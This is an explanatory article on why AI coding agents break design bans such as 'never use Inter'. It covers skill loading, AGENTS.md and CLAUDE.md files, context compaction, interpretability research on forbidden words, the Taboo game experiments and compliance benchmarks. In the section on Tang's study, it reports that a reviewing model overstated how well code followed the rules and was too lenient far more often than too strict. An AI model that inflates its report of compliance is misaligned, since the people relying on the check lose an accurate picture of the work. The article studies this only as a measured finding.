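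The choice of model can matter more than the length of the list. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, although both ran in the same software with the same skills. Newer models usually read skills that suit the task. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), models including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 read a skill in 93% to 100% of runs, but software had compiled those skills from successful attempts at similar tasks.

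An agent may not open a skill file if the file's description doesn't seem to match the task. *mimeo* (2026) built skills from the public work of four experts, but the agent opened them in only 5 of 16 runs. The paper observes that an accurate description of an expert's research agenda may not look relevant to a code review. Design skills may have the same problem with small jobs. A request for a landing page clearly matches a description that mentions web design, but the model may not regard adding a field to a form as design work, even though it also produces interface code.

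Most of these studies also count solved tasks, which understates the harm done when a model misses a design skill. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were installed and 30.9% when 1,000 were, yet its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A capable model can often work out what a skill would have told it, but not that a user dislikes Inter. A page written without the design skill can therefore work well and still use the banned font.

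### Files that load every time

Bans in AGENTS.md, or in Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, reach the model without the agent having to decide to open the file. Vercel got its best result by putting a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, with which the agent passed every test. But that index pointed to facts the model lacked, and a model told to avoid one typeface already knows others, so the result may not apply to design bans.

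Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. Four coding agents worked on 138 tasks from 12 repositories, with and without the developers' own context file. The file raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-generated files lowered it slightly. Context files also made the agents test and explore more, and raised costs by over 20% on average.

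That result is disappointing for anyone who wants more bugs fixed, but the agents followed the instructions in the files well, which is all a design ban requires. The researchers recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions, and a ban on Inter qualifies. Their finding on compliance covers instructions in general, many of them about tools and tests, so it does not give a rate for prohibitions.

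Loading a file does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises keeping it under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence.

A ban can also get lost when an agent delegates work to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context. Developers can add standing instructions to Claude Code's system prompt through an "output style". According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, these instructions apply only to the main conversation and to subagents that copy its whole prompt. If an ordinary subagent writes the page, it never receives a font ban placed in the output style. Developers can avoid this by preloading the design skill into the subagent, which then has the skill's full text from the start.

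### The number of other instructions

A coding agent can send the model a lot of text even when the project is empty. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Code's first request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 contained 19,434 tokens, including its system prompt and tool definitions. Pi, a minimal agent, sent 2,300. Anthropic's general design prompt from 2025 is about 400 tokens, a small addition to either.

The best-known test of how many instructions a model can follow is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. A model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best of 20 models from seven providers included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports and found scores from about 7% to 69%. Newer models do much better, according to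 Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, which describes a rerun about a year later.

IFScale tests whether a model can fit every required word into a report, and it contains no prohibitions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that success depends on how well the required word suits the topic. A ban on a word makes no difference unless the model was going to use it. A list of 500 banned typefaces might be easy to obey, because the model would never have chosen most of them. Only the few it favours, such as Inter, would be difficult to avoid. But bans are not always easier to follow than requirements. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden words 95% of the time and included required ones 98% of the time when each was the only instruction.

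*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) did include bans. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a required first word and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked each rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
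|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

For any single ban the prospects are much better than the zeros suggest. If a model obeys each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it obeys all *N* rules with probability *p*^*N*. Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules then corresponds to

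*p* = 0.238^(1/40) ≈ 0.965,

compared with about 0.994 at 10 rules. On this estimate, the model still obeys an average rule more than 96% of the time, but breaks one or two of the forty in a typical essay. The calculation is rough, because rules can interfere with each other and Eliav's mix of rules changes as the list grows. His scores also combine bans with requirements, so they do not reveal which kind fails first.

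A long skill file and a project's own conventions can quickly add up to forty design rules. Eliav recommends restructuring the instructions at about that number, for example by moving some into a separate checking step.

### Position

Eliav also tested the same block of rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku obeyed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, and Qwen 35B obeyed 5.1 points more. Gemini Flash obeyed 8.7 points fewer, and Qwen 27B 1.8 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. In Claude Code, a skill's text enters the conversation as a message, and CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Moving a ban from the system prompt to a skill or CLAUDE.md could therefore help or hurt, depending on the model.

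Repetition seems to add little. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) compared copies of an instruction in the system prompt, before the question and after it. A score for how closely the answers' wording followed the instruction averaged 73.4% with one copy and 74.8% with two. Placing a single copy after the question instead of earlier made no detectable difference. The instruction prescribed how to structure an answer, so the result may not carry over to bans. If it does, repeating "no Inter" in a skill the model has already read will achieve little. A copy in CLAUDE.md is still useful in case the skill doesn't load.

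### Long sessions

Once the agent opens a skill, its text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. A skill sometimes seems to stop working after the first response, but according to Anthropic, the text is usually still there and the model is using other approaches.

The text of a prohibition can disappear during compaction, when Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary to free space. Claude Code then restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, starting with the most recently used, up to a total of 25,000. A skill used only early in the session can be dropped, and a longer skill loses everything after its first 5,000 tokens. Claude Design's system prompt is about 7,500 tokens long, at the usual estimate of four characters per token, so it would lose its last third if it were a skill.

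Anthropic therefore advises putting the most important instructions near the top. The bans in its general design prompt of 2025 come near the end, which is harmless in such a short prompt but would be risky in a long skill. When Claude Code summarizes a conversation, it drops rules that load only for particular files or folders until the agent works on a matching file again, but it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md. It also rereads up to five recently modified files, so if an earlier page used Inter, that page's code may come back in full even though the ban on Inter is gone.

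A model may fail to find the relevant line even when the text is still in context. Eliav tested this by giving the models up to 512,000 tokens of invented facts and asking about individual ones. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 128,000, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell to 38% when the facts were in plain text, but was between 82% and 87% in the other three formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, and many of its errors were refusals to answer.

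These were questions about facts in one long document. Answering them is easier in one respect than obeying a ban after fifty rounds of edits, because the model can use the question as a cue for what to look for, but it gets no reminder of the ban when it writes `font-family:`. The good scores up to 64,000 tokens make forgetting an unlikely explanation for failures in short sessions, though a model could still disobey a ban it remembers.

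### A ban that conflicts with the project

Suppose a dental practice's website has a shared style sheet that sets the text of every page in Inter. Someone at the practice asks an agent for a page of opening hours "to match the old ones". The agent has Anthropic's original design skill, which bans Inter without exception.

Inter should stay on a site that already uses it, because a page in another typeface would not match the rest. Two of the published design instructions support this. Anthropic's rewritten skill gives the user's brief precedence, and OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4 tell the model to preserve an existing site's established patterns.

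Model developers generally train their models to rank the system prompt above the user's request. The ban does not outrank the request here, because the skill's text is in the conversation and the practice presumably installed the skill for new designs. If a company had put "never use Inter" in the system prompt of its own website builder, the ban would outrank the request, and the model ought to tell the user why the new page looks different.

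The evidence also suggests that Inter is the most likely result in practice. The agent may not open the skill for such a small request. If it reads the old pages first, their code makes it more likely to repeat the same choices in the new page.

The shared style sheet also makes Inter the default. Any page that links to it inherits its font, so visitors will see Inter even if the word never appears in the file the model writes. To obey the ban, the model would have to override the font on the new page, which would then no longer match the rest of the site, or edit the style sheet, which would change the whole site. The capitalised NEVER in the skill pushes the model towards one of these changes, but none of the studies above measured how often it would succeed.

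Lee and colleagues plan to test a related conflict, in which a project convention contradicts the user's request. They will place the convention in a code comment, a project document, an instruction file, the request itself or the system prompt. They will measure whether the agent still opens the relevant skill, but not which instruction the finished code follows. They published the plan in November 2026, before collecting the data.

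The order in which the agent reads the files may also matter. When Vercel told its agent that it "MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and relied on it too heavily. In one test it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration, while an agent told to explore the project first made both changes. Similarly, an agent that reads the dental practice's style sheet before the design skill would see the site's existing typeface before it sees the ban on Inter. The skill's author could also prevent the conflict by banning Inter unless the project already uses it.

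## What happens inside a model when a word is forbidden

A model can violate a prohibition that is in its context. One popular explanation is that the prohibition names what it forbids. "Never use Inter" adds the word "Inter" to the prompt, which makes the model more likely to write it. If this is right, the bans in design skills contribute to the problem they are meant to prevent. Researchers have looked for this effect inside models, but only in plain text and mostly with single words, not in code or interfaces.

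### The white bear in people

The idea comes from psychology experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987, in which people tried not to think of a white bear. Wegner later explained why this is difficult by describing two mental processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for something else to think about. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps that thought easy to bring to mind. According to the theory, people can suppress a thought while they have attention to spare, but if a second task takes up their attention, the search falters while the checking continues, and the thought comes back.

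*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. The thought was much less frequent or accessible among the suppressors (by 1.38 standard deviations) when they had nothing else to do, but somewhat more frequent or accessible (by 0.34) when they also had a second task, such as memorising a string of numbers. When the suppressors stopped and deliberately thought about the subject, they had the thought slightly more than people who had never suppressed it, but this "rebound" was no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers corrected for the bias of small studies towards large effects.

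An earlier analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a small to moderate rebound. But Purdon argues in *Thought Suppression* (2020) that psychologists treat the ironic increase as fact even though the results are inconsistent and depend heavily on how researchers run the experiments.

Under mental load, people trying to suppress a thought had it more often than people trying to have it. The equivalent in a language model would be for "do not use Inter" to produce more Inter than "use Inter" does. People who warn against naming a banned item usually make the weaker claim that "do not use Inter" produces more Inter than not mentioning Inter at all.

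### Semantic pressure

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how a ban changes the probability of the forbidden word. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ____" or "Spill the ____". Each prompt had one version without a ban and one with a ban ("Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer"). Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with a ban, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and Rana's later corrections change its main conclusion.

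The study's central quantity is semantic pressure, P₀, the probability that the model would produce the forbidden word if nothing forbade it. A model can write "Paris" with different capitals and spacing, and some spellings take several tokens. The probability of one spelling is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Adding up the spellings gives

P₀ = Σₛ Πᵢ P(sᵢ | prompt, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁),

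where s is a spelling and sᵢ is its i-th token. Rana then fitted a curve that predicts violations from pressure. In the corrected version it is

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the formula gives a violation probability of σ(−2.674), or about 6%, and for a pressure of 0.9 it gives σ(−0.466), or about 39%. Rana sorted the prompts into five bins by pressure and observed violations in 5% of answers in the lowest bin (below 0.2) and 44% in the highest (0.8 and above). These rates differ slightly from 6% and 39%, probably because many prompts lie near the ends of the scale, where the formula gives 5% (at a pressure of exactly 0) and 45% (at exactly 1).

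These figures are evidence against the simple claim that bans backfire. A word that the model would have produced 90% of the time appears about 39% of the time under a ban, and one it would have produced 10% of the time appears about 6% of the time. The ban helps in both cases, but it leaves far more violations when the model strongly preferred the word.

The exception is a word with almost no pressure. The formula never goes below 5%, so it predicts more violations with a ban on such a word than without one. That could be priming or only a result of the curve's shape. There is also little data for the middle of the curve. In the January version, 84% of the prompts were in the two outer bins, and the violation rate barely changed across the three bins between them, from 20.1% to 20.8%. A low rate, a plateau and a jump would describe those results about as well as a smooth curve.

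### A contest in the last layers

Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, the model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for each possible next token. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, including the ban. The feed-forward network then works on the state at the current position and contributes many of the associations the model learned in training, such as the one between France and Paris.

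Rana defines suppression as the fall in the forbidden word's probability when the prompt includes the ban. In the January figures, it averaged 22.8 percentage points in trials where the model obeyed and 5.2 points in trials where it did not. So the model does not simply ignore the instruction when it fails. The gap is weaker evidence about the cause of failure, because the model is more likely to obey if the ban has already made the word improbable.

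To see where in the model this happens, Rana converted the state after every layer into probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Through layer 20 the forbidden word had almost no probability, with or without a ban. Its probability then rose steeply, and much further in the failures. By the January figures, attention in the last layer lowered the word's probability more in failures (13 points) than in successes (5 points), but the feed-forward network raised it by even more, 39 points in failures and 10 in successes.

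Rana also used activation patching, which tests whether part of a model affects the answer by replacing its internal state. Rana ran the model on the same question with and without the ban, then ran it with the ban again, replacing the state at one layer with the state saved from the run without the ban. In the January version, patching layers 24 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 3 to 7 points, while patching most earlier layers lowered it. Rana concluded that the late layers cause the failures, and the corrected version places the critical layers at 22 to 27.

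That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Overwriting the state after the last layer reproduces the unrestricted answer, so this patch must raise the word's probability whenever the ban had lowered it. Patching shows that the ban has affected the state by the late layers, but not that those layers cause the ban to fail.

### What the correction changed

The January version attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming. It counted a failure as priming if either the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not", or the ban had raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete "By the ____" without using "book". Its attention score was 0.30 for "book" and 0.11 for "do not", and it answered "book". Rana concluded that "explicitly naming the forbidden word is the primary risk factor".

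What the argument lacked was a count of the same signs in the successes. The corrected version supplies one.

| | January 2026 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | σ(−2.40 + 2.27 · P₀) | σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀) |
| Violations in the lowest bin | 9% | 5% |
| Violations in the highest bin | 46% | 44% |
| More attention to the word than to "do not" | Counted as priming | 90% of failures, 93% of successes |
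| Ban raised the word's probability | Counted as priming | 27% of failures, 13% of successes |

The attention pattern is slightly more common when the model obeys, so it cannot explain why the model disobeys. There were already signs of this in the January averages for high-pressure prompts, where the forbidden word received attention scores of 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes, and "do not" received 0.141 and 0.142. In both groups, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not", presumably because it has to know which word to avoid.

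A raised probability is better evidence of priming, which strictly means that the ban made the word more likely. It was twice as common in failures as in successes, so priming may well contribute to some failures. But in nearly three quarters of failures, the ban had not raised the word's probability. In those cases the model produced the word because it was already likely and the ban had not lowered its probability enough.

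Other figures in the January version may also be unreliable. In an example about Brazil's currency, the ban reportedly lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and left it at 0.82, which would require a starting probability of 1.74. The cause may be that version's definition of P₀, which adds the probability of "Real" to that of "Real" followed by a full stop and so counts some answers twice.

Rana compared a ban with no ban, so even a clean measurement of P₀ would not isolate the effect of naming the word. An experiment would also need prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, or forbid it without mentioning it. Rana suggested such prompts in January, including a ban on "the word that rhymes with 'ferris'", but did not test them.

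### The white bear in models

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) borrowed more directly from psychology. They tested whether distracting text weakens a ban, as a second task does in people. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep", and continues with a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. The passage is related to the topic (cows and pigs), grammatical filler, or a restatement of what came before. They then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep". They used about 5,000 such prompts and nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

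Most of the models showed what Mann and colleagues call rebound, which was strongest after related text and weakest after restatements. The published version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* keeps these findings.

The measurement doesn't show that the ban itself causes the rebound, though. Mann and colleagues compared the forbidden word's probability with its average after the longest passages, assuming that the ban has largely worn off by then. But the mention of sheep is also far back in the text by then. Language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in the text, so "sheep" might be more probable soon after "Do not mention sheep" for the same reason that it is more probable soon after "I like sheep". The experiment's prompts with no ban can't separate the two explanations, because they don't mention sheep either.

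At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 and Bloom, had no training in following instructions, so they continue "Do not mention sheep" as they would any other text. The clearest exception to the rebound was GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or none. OpenAI trained this recent model both to follow instructions and to reason before answering. Mann and colleagues suspect that its training on synthetic data is the reason, but they did not test this.

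To find which parts of a model produce the rebound, the researchers switched off attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Of its more than 1,000 heads, most made little difference when switched off, but 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word. The heads that amplified it most were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and the layers after about 20 had smaller effects.

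Rana and Mann's group therefore agree that the ban has an effect, that other parts of the model push the forbidden word's probability back up, and that the outcome depends on which is stronger. They disagree about where this happens. Rana points to feed-forward networks near the end of the model, and Mann and colleagues point to attention heads in the middle. They used different models and methods, so both could be right. Their behavioural results are also consistent, since text about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a natural next word, which is another way of raising semantic pressure.

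### Active inside, absent from the text

Neither study followed the model through a longer answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did so in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, using 17 concepts and 136 short writing tasks. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B received the prompt "Describe an arctic environment" either alone or with one of four additions: a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning one, a ban that described the animal without naming it, or a ban on something unrelated.

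Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state whether a concept is present. On average, the readings were highest when the prompt contained a request for the concept, lower when it contained a ban, and far lower when it didn't mention the concept. The banned concept was therefore still active inside the model. They note that this is not the full white-bear effect, in which a ban would produce a higher reading than a request.

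The model mentioned white bears in 10.0% of answers when given no instruction, and in none under either kind of ban. So the small increase that Rana's formula predicts for unlikely words did not appear here, perhaps because a description of the Arctic leaves a model plenty of other things to write about.

Answers written under the ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers written with no instruction, by 0.012 on the similarity scale. When the prompt banned self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis planning and psychiatric care. The ban that described the concept without naming it had the same average effect. A category ban such as "avoid generic fonts" may likewise activate Inter without mentioning it, if the model associates the two.

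Anthropic has found similar patterns in its much larger Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the models copied out a sentence while instructed either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to. When told not to think about aquariums, most of the models still had the concept more active than an ordinary unrelated word, though less active than when told to think about it. In the older Claude 3 models, the concept was still active in the final layer, where it can influence the next token, but in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded to the ordinary level by that layer.

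Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same ordering using a different technique, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes more likely later on. When Claude failed to keep a forbidden concept off this list, "damn" and "failure" often also appeared on it. Anthropic's researchers think the model may be detecting its own failure.

In both Anthropic experiments, the instruction was about thinking, and the sentence the model copied was unrelated to the forbidden word, so the model had no reason to write that word. The experiments show that a concept can be active inside a model without appearing in its output, but they don't measure how often it appears when it is also the obvious choice, as the font Inter is for a landing page.

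### From a forbidden word to a forbidden font

The party game Taboo comes closer to that situation. A player has to describe a word without using five forbidden words, which are the most obvious ones for describing it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, between 25% and 34% of the descriptions avoided them. When the prompt listed and banned them, Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided them in 91% of its descriptions.

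The researchers also tried to suppress the words in Gemma without naming them. They found the internal pattern that each forbidden word activates most strongly, and pushed the model's state away from those patterns while it wrote. Only 56% of the resulting descriptions were valid. Banning the words by name worked much better, though that may be because the suppression technique is crude.

GPT-OSS-20B, the model that showed no rebound in the sheep experiment, complied in 97% of cases when it could reason before answering and in 72% when it could not. With reasoning, its remaining violations were all words related to a forbidden one, such as another form of the same verb. A similar violation in design would be using Inter Tight when the prompt forbids Inter.

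Reasoning probably helps with typefaces too, because it moves the decision earlier. Rana measured the probability of a word just before the model writes it, but a model that designs a page often chooses its typefaces in a plan, long before it writes `font-family:`. If the plan specifies a serif, the model is unlikely to switch to Inter when it writes the code, so a ban has mostly succeeded or failed by then. Models can also plan without writing the plan down. Anthropic found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word is already active at the start of the line, and that replacing it inside the model changes the whole line.

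One could measure the semantic pressure of a typeface such as Inter by generating a hundred pages without the ban and counting how many use it. If sixty did, Rana's formula would predict that about 22% of pages would still use Inter under a ban. That is probably too high for current design tools. The formula describes a small model that had to answer immediately with a single word, and the forbidden word was usually the only correct answer, so the model had to say something odd or wrong to obey. But hundreds of typefaces would suit a bank's landing page, so a model can avoid Inter with very little effect on the quality of the design.

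Other design bans resemble these experiments less, because a model can break them without writing the forbidden word. A model told to avoid purple gradients can still write `#7c3aed`, a common violet. If priming works by making a model repeat a word it has just read, it could affect a ban on Inter but would have little effect on colour codes. It would have even less effect on identical cards, which a model builds from ordinary layout code that the ban never mentions.

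## How often models obey prohibitions

### Negated prompts since 2022

In 2022, larger language models were worse than smaller ones at following prompts that contained a negation. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, using two prompts for each set. The ordinary prompt asked for a correct answer or a natural ending to a story, and the negated prompt asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. As model size increased, scores rose on ordinary prompts and fell on negated ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50%.

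A model that ignores the negation would get that average. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the correct one with probability *a* whichever prompt it receives. It scores *a* on the ordinary prompts and 1 − *a* on the negated ones, so its average is

(*a* + (1 − *a*)) / 2 = 1/2.

A small model with *a* = 0.6 scores 40% on the negated prompts, and a large one with *a* = 0.9 scores 10%. The large model does worse because it knows more answers, not because it is worse at negation.

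Models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions did a little better but showed the same trend. Training a model on negated prompts improved its scores on those prompts but lowered them on ordinary ones. Jang and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to three 13-year-olds, who beat the best method by about 31 points.

The trend did not hold in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), which used a similar set of negated questions but gave the models more help, such as worked examples with reasoning. With enough help, larger GPT-3 models did better than smaller ones. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) found that the later models they tested still had difficulty with negation, and that within one family of models, accuracy depended more on attention to the negation words than on size.

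These experiments contain hardly any prohibitions, so they are a poor guide to how models respond to design prompts. A model asked for an incorrect answer has to reverse its judgement, while "no purple gradients" only requires it to leave something out.

IFEval, a standard instruction-following benchmark from 2023, uses instructions that a program can check, including bans on commas and on particular words. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that the best models now score near the maximum on such single-request tests. But in longer conversations with several constraints at once, models met only 37.5% of the individual constraints that a program could check, compared with 90.6% of the requirements that needed a judge, such as keeping to a persona.

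Compliance also depends on the type of rule. In *LIFT* (2026), every frontier model scored near the maximum on rules about the number of emoji, but scores varied much more on rules about capital letters, lists, tables and code. Models therefore probably obey a ban on emoji more often than a ban on labels in capitals. Both benchmarks combine prohibitions with requirements in these scores, so they give no compliance rate for prohibitions alone.

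### Coding rules that oppose a habit

No published study seems to measure how often models obey bans on particular fonts, colours or layouts. Benchmarks for generated web pages usually assess the whole page. *WebCoderBench* (2026), for example, uses a language model to judge whether a page works, how it looks and how well it matches the request. A font ban would be at most a small part of that last judgement.

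The closest evidence comes from *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), which tested whether short codes could replace full sentences in instructions to programming models. The study made over 830 calls to 11 models, but most of the compliance data come from 247 runs with seven combinations of models. Each run used one call to design a program, one to write it and one to review it. The twelve tasks were to build four web interfaces, four servers and four Python tools.

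Each task had six rules. Tang labeled two of them "counter-intuitive" in advance, meaning that the model would have to avoid its likely default to follow them. A program then searched the finished code for evidence that the model had followed each rule.

Tang's summary gives failure rates of 10% to 100% for rules that oppose the model's defaults, mostly rules about CSS. That range covers the rules that models failed to follow, and the totals show that most of these rules led to very few failures.

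| Rules | Checks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 conventional rules | 988 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Use CSS Modules (one task) | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| No inline styles (one task) | 21 | 19 | 90% |
| The other 22 counter-intuitive rules | 452 | 10 | 2% |

CSS Modules are separate style files that each apply to one component of a page. Inline styles instead put each element's colours and sizes in the code for that element. The models tended to use inline styles, and still did so in most runs where a rule excluded them.

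Habit may not be the whole explanation, because the CSS Modules rule and the ban on inline styles were awkward to follow in these tasks as well as unfamiliar, unlike replacing one font name with another. The task with the CSS Modules rule also required the whole program to be in one file, but CSS Modules need a separate file. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict, although all 21 runs had both rules. The ban on inline styles apparently applied to a long list that draws only the rows on screen. Such a list has to calculate each row's position as the user scrolls, and inline styles are the usual way to set it.

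Both rules also concern where the CSS goes, and a page can look identical either way. The 81% and 90% figures are evidence that a current model can ignore an explicit rule about interface code, but they don't measure how often a model would obey a ban on purple.

Tang then tested eight more counter-intuitive bans, none about CSS, on Claude Opus alone, with nine runs for each. Claude obeyed seven of them in every run, including bans on Python's logging module and on a common way of formatting text. It broke the eighth, a ban on the `urllib` library, every time. It fetched web pages by a lower-level method, as the rule intended, but still used `urllib.parse`, the part of the library that splits up web addresses. Tang suggests that a ban on a whole library may be easier to break than a ban on one function.

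The format of the rules made no detectable difference to compliance. One task's rules took 587 characters as full sentences and 129 as codes, such as "[!Y]NO TW" for "do not use Tailwind". Average compliance was 97.2% with codes, 96.3% with short phrases and 97.0% with full sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between codes and full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so any real effect is small. All three versions contained the same mixture of requirements and bans, so this comparison measures the effect of length, not of negative wording.

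In a smaller test, the model that wrote the code received the first model's design document but not the original rules. Claude Opus complied with 94.4% of the rules whether or not it saw them. DeepSeek complied with 95.8% without the rules and 98.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with about a dozen runs in each group. So when an agent delegates work, a subagent that never receives a font ban may still comply with it if the main agent writes a permitted font into the plan.

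Models also slightly overstated compliance. The reviewing model estimated it at 96.3%, and the checking program found 95.0%. When the two disagreed, the model was too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times. A software fault that saved the same file 18 times caused an apparently much larger gap in an early round.

The checking program first reported 73 failures, but 26 were false alarms, some caused by code comments that only mentioned a banned item. The table uses the corrected count of 47.

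### Forbidden words in Taboo

Tang did no runs without the rules, so the results show little about how a ban changes behaviour. Candussio and colleagues did include runs without a ban in their study of the party game Taboo. They also tried two forms of constrained decoding, in which software blocks forbidden words while the model writes. The table shows the percentage of valid descriptions for each condition.

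| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Software blocks tokens in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Software checks each finished word | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering the model's internal state | 55.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

The ban in the prompt already prevented most violations. Constrained decoding, in which the software blocks tokens in advance, let through no forbidden words or related forms, but it can look less reliable in the table than it is. Almost all its failures were descriptions that contained the answer itself, which the prompt had not forbidden. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning gave the answer away in 17.5% of its descriptions under constrained decoding, compared with 3.1% when the ban was in the prompt.

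Blocking in advance also rules out unrelated words. The software disabled every token whose beginning matched a forbidden word or its root. One card forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation of dismay that contains the common Italian words "per" (for) and "la" (the). As a result, the software disabled 2,171 tokens, including some for unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). The other method lets the model finish a word, compares the word's root with the forbidden list, and goes back to try again if they match, so unrelated words remain available.

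### Why related forms slip through

The Taboo prompt banned the five words on the card and any word with the same root. The ban reduced use of the listed words much more than use of related forms. The share of Gemma's descriptions containing a listed word fell from 52.1% without the ban to 2.6% with it, a factor of 20. The share containing only a related form fell from 12.3% to 4.6%, a factor of less than three. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning showed the same pattern, though it obeyed less often.

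A likely reason is that the prompt spells out the listed words but leaves the model to work out the related forms. An Italian verb has dozens of forms, which the model often writes with different tokens, and nouns and adjectives can share its root. The model would have to recognise each of these as banned while writing. When GPT-OSS-20B could reason first, it could compare a draft with the list, and both kinds of violation nearly disappeared. Candussio and colleagues describe its remaining violations as related forms only, but their detailed results show a listed word in two of the 194 descriptions and a related form in one.

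People make the same mistake when they have no time to check. Of 39 descriptions that volunteers improvised aloud, 97.4% avoided the listed words, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms. When the volunteers could think before writing, the figures were 100% and 97.5%.

Many design bans depend on models extending them in this way to items they don't list. "No purple" presumably covers violet and indigo, and a ban on cards presumably covers a rounded panel named "tile" in the code. If models avoid related items less reliably than listed ones, a prompt that lists the likely related items should work better. The Taboo results come from two fairly small models working in Italian, where words change form more than in English, so the size of the gap may be different in other settings.

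The researchers also measured how often people could guess the word from a model's description, since that is the point of the game. People guessed it from 23% of the descriptions written with the ban in the prompt, 31% of those from internal steering and 38% of those from constrained decoding. The researchers think that a model with a list of forbidden words in its prompt becomes too cautious and says too little. As a side effect of steering, 45% of those descriptions slipped into another language.

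### Negative wording or conflict with a default

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that developers had written into their software, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them. People who advise rewriting these in positive terms assume that the negative wording is the obstacle. But bans may fail because people write them against things a model tends to do, in which case a positive instruction against the same tendency would also fail.

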